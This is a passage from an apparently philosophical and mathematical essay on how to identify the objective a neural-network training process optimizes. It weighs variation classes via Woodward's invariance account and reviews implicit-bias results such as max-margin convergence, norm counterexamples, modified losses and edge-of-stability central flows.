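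### Three ways to choose

One natural choice is to hold fixed what the engineers held fixed and vary what they left to chance. This usually gives a class of runs that people can actually carry out, with different starting weights and seeds. But this choice doesn't rule out remaining path length as the objective, or weight growth if the engineers start with small weights. It also makes the objective depend on the engineers' habits. If one team always trains on the same dataset and another changes the dataset every week, two identical runs would have different objectives because of what the teams did on other occasions.

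Another option is to choose the class that best explains what happened. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, argues that a generalization can explain something if it is invariant, meaning it would still hold under some interventions on the variables it mentions. An intervention is an idealized experiment that changes one variable so that any effect on another comes only through that change. For example, low barometer readings are correlated with storms, but fixing the dial at a low reading would not produce a storm, so the reading does not explain the storm.

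A candidate objective has to survive changes to the things it mentions, such as the weights and the targets. Woodward notes that even a purely accidental generalization survives many background changes. If all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on a certain day are dimes, they would still be dimes if Mars were somewhere else, but putting a penny in the pocket would not turn it into a dime. Likewise, if a candidate objective still holds after the training script is renamed, that is not evidence for it.

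Woodward's account also gives a reason to prefer the loss to the remaining path length. Programmers can edit the loss, which changes the path the weights take. They can change the remaining path length only by changing something else, such as the loss, the weights or the update rule, so the length is more like the barometer reading. Programmers can often strengthen or weaken an implicit regularizer directly through a setting, so this argument doesn't rule out all implicit regularizers. For example, raising the learning rate makes a² − b² shrink faster.

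Invariance comes in degrees, which Woodward illustrates with an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo. The relation between a car's gas pedal and its speed holds on a flat, dry road while the engine is in good order. The physical laws behind the engine hold in all those conditions and many more. By this standard, the schema ½(ab − y)² is better than ½(ab − 1)², because it holds for every new starting point that the fixed function does, and for new targets as well. But a limited range does not disqualify a generalization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) notes that Hooke's law describes a spring only until someone stretches it too far. We could therefore keep the claim that training reduces the stated loss, and treat learning rates too large for that loss to fall as outside the claim's range.

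Comparing the ranges of changes under which two claims hold does not always show which claim is better. Suppose a particular optimizer tends to find small weights. "Training reduces the loss" still holds if we change the optimizer, but it leaves open which of the zero-loss weights a run reaches. "Training reduces the loss and keeps the weights small" is more informative about that, but it may fail for another optimizer. Woodward answers that each field treats certain changes as especially important. Physicists expect fundamental laws to hold when they move or rotate a system, and microeconomists want generalizations that survive changes in prices and information but don't mind if brain surgery disrupts them. Machine learning may not have a comparable standard for claims about objectives. Conee and Feldman also doubt that each belief has a single best explanation, since the value of an explanation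 depends on its use.

The widest type doesn't necessarily explain best, because Woodward distinguishes invariance from scope, the number of systems that a generalization covers. A law about a single unusual spring can hold over a wide range of stretches, and discovering more springs like it would not improve the explanation. Similarly, the success of gradient methods on millions of other networks doesn't by itself improve the explanation of this run.

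The remaining option is to choose the class of variations to suit the question. Someone who wants to know whether a result will replicate should vary the seed and starting weights. Someone planning to retrain the network on next month's data should vary the data, and someone choosing between optimizers should vary the update rule. These people may identify different objectives for the same training process without contradicting each other, because they are asking different questions.

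Conee and Feldman reject a similar proposal for reliabilism. When Jones says that Smith knows there is a maple tree nearby, he probably has no particular type of process in mind, yet his remark is clearly true. This objection is much weaker here, because our judgments about what training optimizes are less firm. They also point out that a speaker can be wrong about the process. Jones may think that Smith identified a bird from a brief glimpse when she recognized its song. That objection applies to training too. If someone asks about plain gradient descent and the run used momentum, the class they have in mind doesn't contain the run.

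The best of these options seems to be choosing, from the types a run actually belongs to, the one that fits the question being asked, and using Woodward's account to limit the variations to relevant ones. The drawback is that the proposal must then give up the idea of one function that a process "really" optimizes. A claim about the objective is incomplete unless it includes the variation class, as in "½(ab − 1)², for this dataset and small steps".

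### Replacing the loss

Replacing the loss is a bigger change than any of the others. Under gradient flow, swapping L for −L reverses the direction in which the weights move at every point, so each path runs backwards. Any function of the weights that falls along a path under L rises along it under −L. This holds for every network, so no fixed function of the weights passes the test if the variation class contains both losses. Only a schema that takes the loss itself as an input can pass, and the obvious one is the value of whatever loss the code contains.

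One reading is that the algorithm has no objective of its own and takes one as an input. On this reading, gradient descent is a general method for reducing functions, and it makes no sense to ask which function is its true objective. Averaging over the functions it could be given would not reveal one, just as averaging over passengers would not reveal a taxi's true destination.

On the other reading, the training process includes the loss, so replacing the loss replaces the process. The new process descends the new loss, but this doesn't show that the old process lacked an objective. The replacement supports the claim that the old process had the old loss as its objective, because it is an intervention in Woodward's sense. The programmer changes only the loss, and the weights end up with different values as a result.

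The readings need not conflict, because they can be about different things. The algorithm alone can lack an objective while the algorithm together with a loss has one. Hubinger and colleagues say the base optimizer has a base objective, which makes sense if they mean the algorithm together with its loss. We can't tell which description is right from the layout of the code, because one programmer may write the loss into the training script while another passes it as an argument, and the two scripts can do exactly the same calculations.

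The algorithm may still contribute something, because some function might fall whatever loss the programmer supplies. The two-weight network has such a function. For any smooth loss that depends only on the output, a step of gradient descent multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²g², where η is the learning rate and g is the rate at which the loss changes as ab increases. From (2, 1) with a learning rate of 0.1, the loss ½(ab − 1)² gives (1.9, 0.8), which lowers the product from 2 to 1.52. The loss −ab, which is lower for larger products, gives (2.1, 1.2) and raises the product to 2.52. In both cases a² − b² falls from 3 to 2.97. If the steps are not too large, the difference between a² and b² never grows under any such loss, so it is closer than any loss to being an objective of the algorithm itself. But this effect depends on the architecture as well as the algorithm, and it disappears under gradient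 flow, where a² − b² stays constant for every loss on the output.

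## Preferences that come from the starting point and the model

The shrinking of a² − b² depends on steps of finite size, but other regularities persist under gradient flow, where the steps are infinitely small. A model with more weights than it needs usually has many weight settings with zero loss, and gradient flow stops at the first one it reaches. Which one it reaches depends on the starting weights and on how the model turns weights into outputs.

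### Descended and selected functions

Suppose the loss for two weights is L = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², which is zero at every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. Both entries of the gradient equal w₁ + w₂ − 2, so the two weights move by the same amount and their difference never changes. A run from (0, 0) therefore ends at (1, 1), and a run from (2, −1) ends at (2.5, −0.5). In both runs the weights move at right angles to the line, so they end at the solution nearest the start.

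Distance from the start thus determines where each run ends, even though it rises throughout the run, from 0 to 1.41 in one case and from 0 to 0.71 in the other. Similarly, someone who walks straight from home to the nearest point on a lake shore gets further from home with every step.

A function is descended if its value falls along the run. It is selected if the run ends where the function is lowest among all weights with zero loss. In this example, the loss is descended, while distance from the start is selected but never descended. Either property can hold in a single run or in every run of a variation class.

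The solution that training selects can look like the result of a hidden penalty. Suppose a programmer adds the small penalty 0.005(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss. Gradient flow from the origin then ends at (0.995, 0.995), almost exactly where it ends without the penalty. From (2, −1), the weights stop at (2.5, −0.5) without the penalty. With it, they first approach the line of solutions near that point and then move slowly along the line to (0.995, 0.995). Varying the starting weights therefore distinguishes a process that shrinks the weights from one that only moves straight to the nearest solution. If every run starts at the origin, the final weights are too similar to tell the two processes apart.

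Whether a selected function belongs in the objective depends on what we mean by an objective. Hubinger and colleagues define the base objective broadly, as a criterion for choosing between systems, and this fits selection at least as well as descent. But an objective schema isn't allowed to take the starting weights as an input, and distance from the start does. If all runs start at the origin, the size of the weights can replace that distance, and size is a legitimate function of the weights. So "training finds the smallest solution" holds for a variation class whose only start is the origin, and fails once the class includes a start at (2, −1).

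### Large margins

In some classification problems the starting point stops mattering. A linear classifier labels an example x as positive or negative according to the sign of w · x. If we flip the sign of every input with a negative label, the classifier is correct when w · x is positive. A dataset is linearly separable if some w gets every example right. On separable data, the exponential loss, which is the sum of e^(−w·x) over the examples, has no minimum at any finite weights, because doubling a w that separates the data always lowers the loss. The weights therefore keep growing as training continues. Only their direction affects the labels, and usually many directions separate the data.

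Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent approaches the direction with the largest margin. The margin is the smallest value of w · x/|w| over the examples, or how far the closest example is from the wrong side. Their theorem covers every linearly separable dataset, every starting point and every step size below a stated bound, for the exponential loss, the common logistic loss and others with a similar tail. As the weights grow, the terms for the closest examples become much larger than the rest, so the gradient becomes a combination of those examples alone. The starting weights' influence on the direction disappears because the total added to them grows without limit.

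A dataset with the two inputs (1, 0) and (0, 2) shows how this happens. The loss is e^(−w₁) + e^(−2w₂), and the largest margin is 0.894, in the direction (2, 1). After gradient flow has run for time t, w₁ is exactly log(t + e^(w₁(0))) and w₂ is exactly ½ log(4t + e^(2w₂(0))).

| Starting weights | Margin at the start | Margin at t = 100 | Margin at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0 | 0.848 | 0.876 |
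| (0, 3) | 0 | 0.810 | 0.876 |
| (2, 1) | 0.894 | 0.841 | 0.876 |

All three runs approach the same direction, so training selects for the margin robustly across starting points. But in the run from (2, 1), the margin starts at its best possible value, falls to about 0.83, and then slowly recovers. The negative of the margin therefore fails a test that requires a decrease at every step, and passes only over very long stretches.

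The stretches have to be long because the margin improves far more slowly than the loss. Between the last two columns the loss falls about ten-thousandfold, from roughly 0.01 to 0.00000125, and the margin is still short of its maximum. Soudry and colleagues show that the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, while the margin's distance from its maximum shrinks in proportion to 1/log t. So the limiting direction may be a poor description of a run of ordinary length. They suggest the slow margin improvement is why further training can help even after a classifier makes no mistakes on its training examples. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (2026) is about the early part of training.

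The stated loss partly explains the preference for a large margin. Among weight vectors of the same large Euclidean length, the one with the largest margin has the lowest loss, because the closest example dominates the sum. Gradient descent contributes the Euclidean measure of length. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, instead approaches the largest margin when length is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Soudry and colleagues also stress that adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's step, change the result. The preference for the largest Euclidean margin is therefore robust to changes in the data and the starting point, but not to a change in the update rule.

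*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that a large margin matters in practice because standard bounds guarantee that predictors with large margins do well on new examples. The length of the weights, however, goes to infinity.

### The scale of the starting weights

For regression the start keeps its influence, and it can change which function training selects. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked this out completely for a linear model with an unusual parametrization. The model predicts the sum of βᵢxᵢ, but each coefficient βᵢ is a difference of two squared weights, uᵢ² − vᵢ². Every weight starts at the same value α, so every coefficient starts at zero. If gradient flow reaches zero loss, it ends at the solution that minimizes

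Q_α(β) = α² Σ q(βᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

For large α, this function is nearly proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients (the squared ℓ2 norm). As α approaches zero, it behaves like the sum of their absolute values (the ℓ1 norm), which favours solutions with many zero coefficients. Suppose the data contain a single example, which requires β₁ + 2β₂ = 2.

| Starting value α | β₁ | β₂ |
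|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 1 |

This happens because each weight changes at a rate proportional to its own size. From a tiny start, the weights attached to the larger input grow exponentially faster and fit the example before the others have grown much. From a large start, the weights hardly change relative to their size, and the model behaves like ordinary linear regression. Woodworth and colleagues call these the rich and kernel regimes. In the kernel regime, training ends at the solution nearest the start, and the starting weights determine how that distance is measured.

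Training can come close to the ℓ2 solution with a moderately large α, but α may have to be exponentially small to come close to the ℓ1 solution. When only a few of the d coefficients matter, the number of examples needed to perform well grows with log d for the ℓ1 solution and with d for the ℓ2 solution.

Lyons's scheme would treat α as a setting, which would make Q_α an objective schema. But in this model α also fixes the whole starting point, and a schema may not depend on the starting point. A result from Woodworth and colleagues partly avoids this problem. When the weights start at different sizes, their relative sizes affect the solution if the overall scale is large, but stop mattering as the scale approaches zero. The ℓ1 norm is therefore selected across a whole class of small starting points, and identifying it requires no information about which one was used. Training still does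 not descend the norm, because the coefficients begin at zero and the norm has to rise from there.

### One regularizer for every dataset

In the examples so far, a single function picks the solution for all the datasets in question. Researchers hoped that this would carry over to neural networks, perhaps with a different norm for each architecture. (A norm is a measure of size that doubles when a vector or matrix doubles and never makes a sum larger than its parts.)

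Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, tested this hope on matrix completion, the task of filling in the missing entries of a table. The model is a product of two or more matrices, which is equivalent to a neural network without nonlinearities. An earlier conjecture held that gradient descent from small starting weights finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. A later conjecture held that no norm could explain which solution it finds.

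Razin and Cohen's counterexample is a 2-by-2 matrix with a missing top left entry, x. The known entries are 1 in the top right, 1 in the bottom left and 0 in the bottom right. Minimizing any norm would keep x within a bounded range, and the most common norms are smallest at x = 0. Let z be the model's current bottom right entry, and p and q its current values for the two entries that should be 1. The determinant is then xz − pq. Razin and Cohen show that its sign never changes under gradient flow if the layers start balanced, which is approximately true of small random starts. If the determinant starts positive, xz must stay above pq. When training has brought z down to 0.01 and p and q close to 1, x must be at least about 100. As the loss goes to zero, x goes to infinity, and so does every norm of the matrix.

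A random start gives a positive determinant with probability one half, however small the weights are. In such runs the matrix approaches rank 1, so Razin and Cohen propose that low rank describes the outcome better than a small norm. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) restates the theorem, which covers only starts with a positive determinant and so doesn't show that low rank is selected from every start. Razin and Cohen prove that the loss reaches zero for one special start of a two-matrix model, and rely on experiments for the others. The counterexample doesn't depend on the bottom right entry being exactly 0. If that entry is a small number instead, x stays finite but can still be far larger than any given norm would allow.

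Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, considered functions of any kind, not only norms. Their model is a single neuron, which computes w · x and applies an activation function to the result. If the activation function is strictly increasing, a run that reaches zero loss ends at the solution nearest the start, as in the example of two weights that add up to 2. The ReLU, the most common activation function, is not strictly increasing because it turns every negative number into 0.

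The training set has three examples, with inputs (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ) and targets 16, 18 and 0. The weights (5, −1, s) fit all three for any s ≤ 0 and any γ ≥ 0. Training starts at the origin and first raises the second weight, so the neuron gives a positive output for the third example. Gradient flow corrects this error partly by lowering the third weight. Later the second weight falls until it and the third weight sum to 0. The neuron's output for the third example is then 0, and the third weight stops changing. It ends at 0 when γ = 0, about −0.04 when γ = 1 and about −0.21 when γ = 5.

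Suppose that, on every dataset, training picks a solution that minimizes some function R. On this set of solutions, R must then have its lowest value at (5, −1, 0), (5, −1, −0.04) and (5, −1, −0.21), because training reaches each of them for some value of γ. Rotating the inputs rotates the whole run, and scaling the targets scales it, so R must also be equal at many other pairs of points. By chaining such pairs together, Vardi and Shamir prove that R is constant everywhere except possibly at the origin, so it cannot favor one nonzero solution over another.

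The same paper contains a positive result. Under gradient flow on a ReLU neuron, the distance from the weights to any zero-loss solution never increases, so a run that reaches zero loss ends at most twice as far from its start as the nearest solution. If the run starts at the origin, the final weights are at most twice as long as they need to be. Training therefore approximately selects for a small Euclidean norm, even though it selects for nothing exactly. There are infinitely many of these distances, so this is another case where the property of never increasing picks out too many functions.

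Vardi and Shamir then add a second weight v that multiplies the neuron's output. When the weights start very close to zero, gradient flow keeps v almost equal to the length of w. Any function that describes gradient flow's preference on every dataset must be constant across weights with this balance, so it can capture only the balance. This second result is not fully proven, because they checked one property of the runs only by simulation.

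### Convex problems built to defeat a regularizer

Dauber and colleagues show that these failures don't require a ReLU or products of matrices. They occur even when every example has a convex loss, where optimization is supposed to be well behaved. In their setting, stochastic gradient descent starts at the origin, uses each of T examples once with a fixed step size, and outputs the average of the weights it passed through. If a regularizer r explains the output, no other weights should have both an equal or lower training loss and a clearly lower r. This condition is less strict than exact selection, since the output may have any training loss.

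The argument begins with regularizers that have to work for every problem. Take a loss that is zero on the horizontal segment from (0, 1) to (b, 1). Elsewhere it is ½(w − v)ᵀΣ(w − v), where v is the point on the segment that minimizes this expression and Σ is the matrix with rows (1, ½) and (½, 1). The solution nearest the origin is (0, 1). But the negative gradient at the origin is (½, 1), so weights that start there move right as well as up until the minimizing v leaves the end of the segment. After that they move straight up. With a long enough segment, gradient flow ends at (0.192, 1).

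If Σ is instead the identity matrix, the loss is still zero on the same segment, but the weights go straight up to (0, 1). A regularizer that explained both outcomes would have to take its lowest value on the segment at both points. No strongly convex function can do this, because it curves upwards everywhere and so has only one lowest point on any segment. This rules out the squared length of the weights, among others.

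For other admissible regularizers, Dauber and colleagues choose two points where r differs. They then rotate the construction and adjust the segment to get a problem where both points have zero loss but training goes to the one with the higher penalty. Each of these problems uses the same function for every example, so the result also holds for gradient descent without randomness.

Because one could argue that the regularizer should suit the problem, Dauber and colleagues also allow r to depend on the source of the examples, though not on the particular sample. Their construction uses two convex functions on a plane. The first training step takes the weights to a different point for each function. Each function has the same loss at both points, so the loss gives no reason to prefer either. They then make many copies of this plane, and each example uses one copy and one of the two functions,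 both chosen at random.

After T examples, chance has determined the position of the weights in a number of planes proportional to T. Each random choice moves the weights by an amount proportional to the step size η, so the outputs from two samples are typically about η√T apart. This distance is substantial when η is around 1/√T, the usual choice in theory. Two equally likely samples then give far-apart outputs with the same loss, and a strongly convex r, which has a single lowest point, must be wrong about at least one of them. In the theorem, this happens with probability at least 0.1.

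When any kind of regularizer is allowed, the claim is weaker. Dauber and colleagues accept that some regularizer r may describe the output, but show that r may not narrow down the possible weights enough to explain good performance. The set of weights that do as well as the output on both r and the training loss can be so rich that, in some other convex problem with 2T examples, one of them could fit all the examples and still do badly on new ones.

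The results that let r depend on the source require about as many weights as examples, up to a constant factor. With far more examples than weights, any weights inside a fixed ball do about as well on new examples as on old ones, so staying in the ball is already an adequate explanation. Dauber and colleagues leave open whether a strongly convex regularizer could still describe the output in that regime. They have a partial answer in two dimensions, but it uses examples whose individual losses are not convex.

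### Success where every penalty fails

Kale, Sekhari and Sridharan (2021), in *SGD*, object that the amount by which stochastic gradient descent misses the regularized optimum in Dauber and colleagues' general result depends on the regularizer and can be vanishingly small. The algorithm might therefore still be approximately minimizing a penalized loss. When every example has a convex loss, minimizing the training loss plus a suitable multiple of the squared length of the weights learns as well as any method can. Kale and colleagues look for a sharper separation, in which stochastic gradient descent learns and penalized minimization doesn't.

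They get one by requiring only the average loss over the source to be convex. In their problem, an example consists of a label y and a list x whose entries are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its loss is y times the distance from w to a fixed target, counting only the coordinates where x is 1. The label is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Because the average label is positive, the expected loss is convex and lowest at the target.

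Suppose there are n examples and more than 2ⁿ weights. With constant probability, some coordinate happens to be 0 in every positive example and 1 in every negative one. The training loss keeps falling as the weight on that coordinate grows, so minimizing the loss gives a useless answer. Preventing this takes a strong penalty on the length of the weights, which also pulls them away from the target. Kale and colleagues prove that for every regularizer chosen before seeing the examples, there is a problem of this kind where penalized minimization fails by a constant amount, even if the strength of the penalty may depend on the examples.

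Stochastic gradient descent succeeds because it uses each example once. The current weights don't depend on the next example, so on average the next step follows the gradient of the expected loss on new examples. After n steps, the average of the weights has an expected loss within a constant times 1/√n of the best possible. In the test of counterfactual robustness, this is a rare case where we can use the data to choose between candidate objectives. One-pass training reliably lowers the expected loss on new examples, up to random fluctuations near the minimum, and no combination of the training loss and a fixed penalty describes the result. The argument fails on a second pass through the data, when the examples are no longer new, and people commonly train large networks with several passes.

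### What carries over to deep networks

Vardi and Shamir's theorem applies most broadly, because a single ReLU neuron is a special case of larger ReLU networks. A general rule such as "training with the square loss finds the zero-loss weights with the smallest norm" would have to hold for a single neuron too, and it doesn't. The convex constructions carry over less directly. Kale and colleagues give an example with a small two-layer ReLU network, but they compare stochastic gradient descent there only with minimizing the training loss without a penalty. They also say it would be a stretch to claim that practical networks look like their constructions.

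None of this shows that deep networks lack consistent tendencies. The theorems concern one function that works for every dataset, and their proofs use datasets designed to make such a function fail. Training only on photographs gives a narrower variation class, and some function might be selected throughout it. An approximate rule may also be enough. For a single neuron, it is useful to know that training ends within a factor of two of the smallest norm, even though this doesn't determine the exact endpoint.

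Another option is to let the regularizer depend on the data, which an objective schema permits. Vardi and Shamir recommend looking for such a regularizer but point out that the idea is empty without further limits, since one could define it as 0 at the weights gradient flow returns for that dataset and 1 everywhere else. Remaining path length caused the same problem for descended functions, and the remedy is again to require some kind of simplicity. The margin meets such a requirement because it depends on the data through a short formula. Results about margins also extend to some deeper networks. Vardi and Shamir cite several for classification with homogeneous networks, where multiplying all the weights by a positive constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant, and they remark that classification losses are easier to analyse than the square loss.

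These theorems don't count against the stated loss. Gradient flow never raises it, from any start, on Razin and Cohen's matrix or on Vardi and Shamir's neuron, whatever happens to the norms. Training can stop before the loss reaches zero, since a ReLU neuron with a negative w · x for every example has a zero gradient and doesn't move, but the test only requires a function to fall until the weights stop moving. The theorems refute only the further claim that, among the weights with zero loss, training always ends at those with the lowest value of one fixed function. For a ReLU neuron trained with the square loss, exactly which solution training reaches depends on the path that the data produce, and no second function of the weights can be added to the objective to account for it.

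## Changing the step size

Many theorems about which solution training reaches assume infinitely small steps, but actual training uses finite ones. Engineers often try several learning rates η, so a variation class that reflects real training has to include different values of η. A larger η can make the stated loss rise on some steps and can lead to a different solution.

### A correction for small steps

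One step of gradient descent moves the weights by −η∇L, because it uses the gradient at the starting point for the whole step. Gradient flow keeps adjusting its direction, so over a time η it moves the weights by about −η∇L + (η²/2)H∇L, where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Barrett and Dherin worked out in 2021 which flow passes close to the points that gradient descent visits. For small η, it is gradient flow on a modified loss,

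L + (η/4)|∇L|².

The gradient of |∇L|² is 2H∇L, so the added term changes the velocity by −(η/2)H∇L. Over a time η, this cancels the extra movement.

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give this derivation and extend it to mini-batches, where the added term penalizes the average squared gradient of the individual batches. Their version describes the average outcome over all possible batch orders. It requires the learning rate times the number of batches per pass through the data to be small, which they call an extreme approximation.

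In the two-weight network, |∇L|² equals 2L(a² + b²), so the modified loss is

L(1 + (η/2)(a² + b²)).

This term multiplies the loss by a penalty on the size of the weights, so it vanishes at every solution and doesn't rank one solution above another. It affects only the path the weights take to a solution. Gradient flow on the original loss keeps a² − b² constant, but on the modified loss a² − b² shrinks at a rate of η(ab − 1)² times its current size, so a run that starts with a² ≠ b² ends with smaller weights. The table shows the final value of a² + b² for runs from (2, 1).

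| Learning rate | Gradient flow on L | Gradient flow on the modified loss | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.606 | 3.583 | 3.570 |
| 0.6 | 3.606 | 3.538 | 2.148 |

The modified loss accounts for a little under two thirds of the gap between gradient flow and gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1, but less than 5% at 0.6.

Whether the modified loss could be the objective depends on what we require of an objective. If training has to follow the function's steepest descent, no single modified loss qualifies at every learning rate, because the added term is proportional to η. The formula L + (η/4)|∇L|², which takes η as an input, can qualify as long as the steps are small. If the function only has to decrease during training, the test is too easy to pass. In the two-weight network, the modified loss for η = 0.1 decreases from every start under gradient flow on L, even though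 gradient flow takes no finite steps that would need correcting.

### A large step from (2, 1)

The run with η = 0.6 starts at (2, 1), where the gradient is (1, 2), so the first step subtracts (0.6, 1.2) and overshoots the curve of solutions.

| Step | Weights | Loss | Modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | (1.4, −0.2) | 0.819 | 1.311 |
| 2 | (1.246, 0.875) | 0.004 | 0.007 |

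The run then settles at about (1.211, 0.826). The loss and the modified loss both rise on the first step, so both fail a test that requires a fall at every step. If we average over successive pairs of steps, the loss falls from 0.66 to 0.41 and keeps falling, so it passes the averaged version of the test.

Gradient descent also reaches a flatter solution than gradient flow does. Flatness is usually measured by sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature of the loss in its most steeply curved direction. At any solution of the two-weight network, the sharpness is a² + b². It is 3.61 at the gradient flow solution and 2.15 at the gradient descent solution.

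Gradient descent could not have settled at the sharper solution. Close to a solution, each step multiplies the error ab − 1 by about 1 − η(a² + b²). The error shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, so the sharpness a² + b² must be below 2/η, or 3.33 when η is 0.6. At the solution that gradient flow finds, the factor is −1.16, so a small error would change sign and grow at every step. At the solution that gradient descent finds, the factor is −0.29, so a small error shrinks.

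So from any starting point, apart from rare coincidences, a run that settles does so where the sharpness is at most 2/η. Training does not minimize sharpness within this limit, though. The flattest solutions, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), have a sharpness of 2, and the run from (2, 1) settles at a sharper solution.

### How oscillation lowers sharpness

In large networks, training often reaches the limit and stays there. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, illustrate this with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained it on some of the small photographs in CIFAR-10, using all the examples at every step and a learning rate of 0.01. The sharpness rose until about step 2,900, when it reached 2/η, which is 200. It then hovered around that value while the loss went up and down from step to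 step but fell over long stretches. This regime is called the edge of stability.

Two parts of this need explaining. The first is why sharpness rises at all, and Cohen and colleagues leave that open. The second is why training doesn't blow up once the sharpness passes 2/η, as it would in a bowl of fixed curvature. The reason is that oscillation itself pushes the sharpness down, and a made-up loss with two weights shows how:

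L = ½yx² − y.

This is a valley along the y axis. Its curvature from side to side is y, so it gets narrower as y grows, and the term −y pushes training toward the narrow end. With η = 0.1, the limit 2/η is 20. Each step multiplies x by 1 − 0.1y and adds 0.1 − 0.05x² to y. From x = 1 and y = 22, training goes through the following cycle:

1. Since y is above 20, the factor 1 − 0.1y is below −1. The weights jump from one side of the valley to the other, and each jump lands further out: x goes from 1 to −1.2, 1.45 and −1.75.
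2. The jumps also affect y. The term 0.05x² lowers y whichever side the weights are on, so its effects add up, while the sideways movements largely cancel.
3. At first x² is below 2 and y still rises a little, to 22.08. As x grows, the push downward gets stronger, and after ten steps y is 19.28.
4. The factor is now −0.93, so the oscillation starts to shrink. Once x² is below 2 again, y rises and the cycle can repeat.

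In the process the loss climbs from −11 to about 163, so the run would look like a failure to anyone who stopped watching at step ten.

Networks behave similarly. Suppose the weights are displaced by x from the middle of a valley, in the direction u of the steepest curvature, and let S be the sharpness. Cohen and colleagues, building on earlier work by Damian, Nichani and Lee, expand the gradient at the displaced point as

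∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S,

where ∇L, S and ∇S are the values in the middle of the valley. The second term changes sign with x and produces the jumps. The third never changes sign, so every step includes a small step of gradient descent on the sharpness, of size ½ηx². Standard analyses of gradient descent stop at the second term and therefore miss the effect.

When several directions reach the limit together, their oscillations interact, often chaotically. In the vision transformer, a second eigenvalue of the Hessian reached 200 at about step 3,600.

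### The central flow

Cohen and colleagues avoid these details by averaging over the oscillation. They call the averaged path the central flow. When only one direction is at the limit, it is

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S),

where w is the averaged position and σ² is the average of x². Before the sharpness reaches 2/η, σ² is zero and this is gradient flow. At the limit, they choose the σ² that exactly stops the sharpness from rising any further, which is 2(∇S · −∇L)/|∇S|². In the made-up valley this gives 2, the value of x² at which the two pushes on y balance.

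The same path can be described more simply as gradient flow on L constrained to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. When the path reaches the boundary and gradient flow would take it outside, it moves along the boundary instead. The learning rate therefore sets both the speed of training and the size of the region.

The loss falls along this path, and the proof is short when only one direction is at the limit. The flow discards the part of −∇L along ∇S and follows the remaining part, p, which is perpendicular to ∇S. The loss then changes at the rate η∇L · p. Because the discarded part is perpendicular to p, this rate equals −η|p|², which is never positive. Cohen and colleagues prove the result for any number of directions. They also prove that, from the same point, the loss never falls faster along the central flow than along gradient flow.

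This supports the stated loss as a candidate objective, but the loss that falls is the one at the averaged weights, which can differ greatly from the average of the losses. In the valley, the averaged path comes to rest at x = 0 and y = 20, where the loss is −20. Oscillation with an average x² of 2 adds ½ · 20 · 2 = 20, so the average loss is 0. Just before the oscillation began, the loss was close to −20. A test that averages the loss over a window of steps would therefore show a rise when training reaches the edge, while a test that averages the weights first would not. In the experiments, the average loss nevertheless falls over long stretches.

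The proof also applies to the flow, and only experiments connect the flow to gradient descent. For the vision transformer, the averaged path stayed close to the real weights during the part of the run shown, while gradient flow moved steadily away from them. The flow also predicted the size of the oscillations in each direction. Cohen and colleagues got broadly similar results on six architectures, using image classification and a sorting task.

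They also tested Barrett and Dherin's modified loss. It was slightly more accurate than gradient flow before the edge of stability but failed at the edge, where most of the difference between gradient flow and gradient descent arises. The one-dimensional loss ½Sx² shows why it has to fail. The modified loss is then ½Sx²(1 + ηS/2), and gradient flow on it takes x smoothly to zero for any positive S. Gradient descent on the original loss jumps past zero at every step once ηS exceeds 1. A flow in one dimension can't jump past its resting point, so no added penalty can reproduce this.

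The derivation of the central flow is informal and covers only training on the full dataset without momentum. The flow becomes less accurate as the learning rate grows, and at very large learning rates a real run sometimes diverges midway when the flow does not. The flow is often less accurate for cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification and language models, than for squared error, and it can break down for networks with ReLUs. The experiments used small networks because calculating the flow takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues also assume that training starts below the sharpness limit, so their claim doesn't cover the run from (2, 1) with η = 0.6, which starts at a sharpness of 5.85, well above the limit of 3.33.

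Within these limits, the stated loss, measured on the averaged path, survives a change in the learning rate. The sharpness term is harder to count as part of the objective. Sharpness rises during the first part of training and then stays level, so training isn't descending it. The term ½σ²∇S isn't the gradient of a fixed penalty either, since σ² changes along the path. It acts more like the force a wall exerts on something leaning against it. The objective at the edge is probably best stated as a schema with a constraint: reduce L while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η.

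### RMSProp

Some optimizers may not be optimizing the stated loss, even on the averaged path. RMSProp keeps a running average ν of the squared gradient for each weight and divides that weight's step by the square root of ν. Adam is RMSProp with momentum.

Cohen and colleagues first analyse a simplified version with one ν for all the weights. At the edge of stability, oscillation makes the gradients larger, which raises ν and shortens the steps. On average, the step size settles at 2/S, the largest stable value for the current sharpness S, whatever learning rate the engineer chose. The learning rate then controls only how strongly the oscillation pushes the sharpness down. A larger learning rate often slows training at first but leads to flatter regions where the steps can be longer. When Cohen and colleagues removed this push from the flow and kept the step size rule, the loss fell more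 slowly in the long run.

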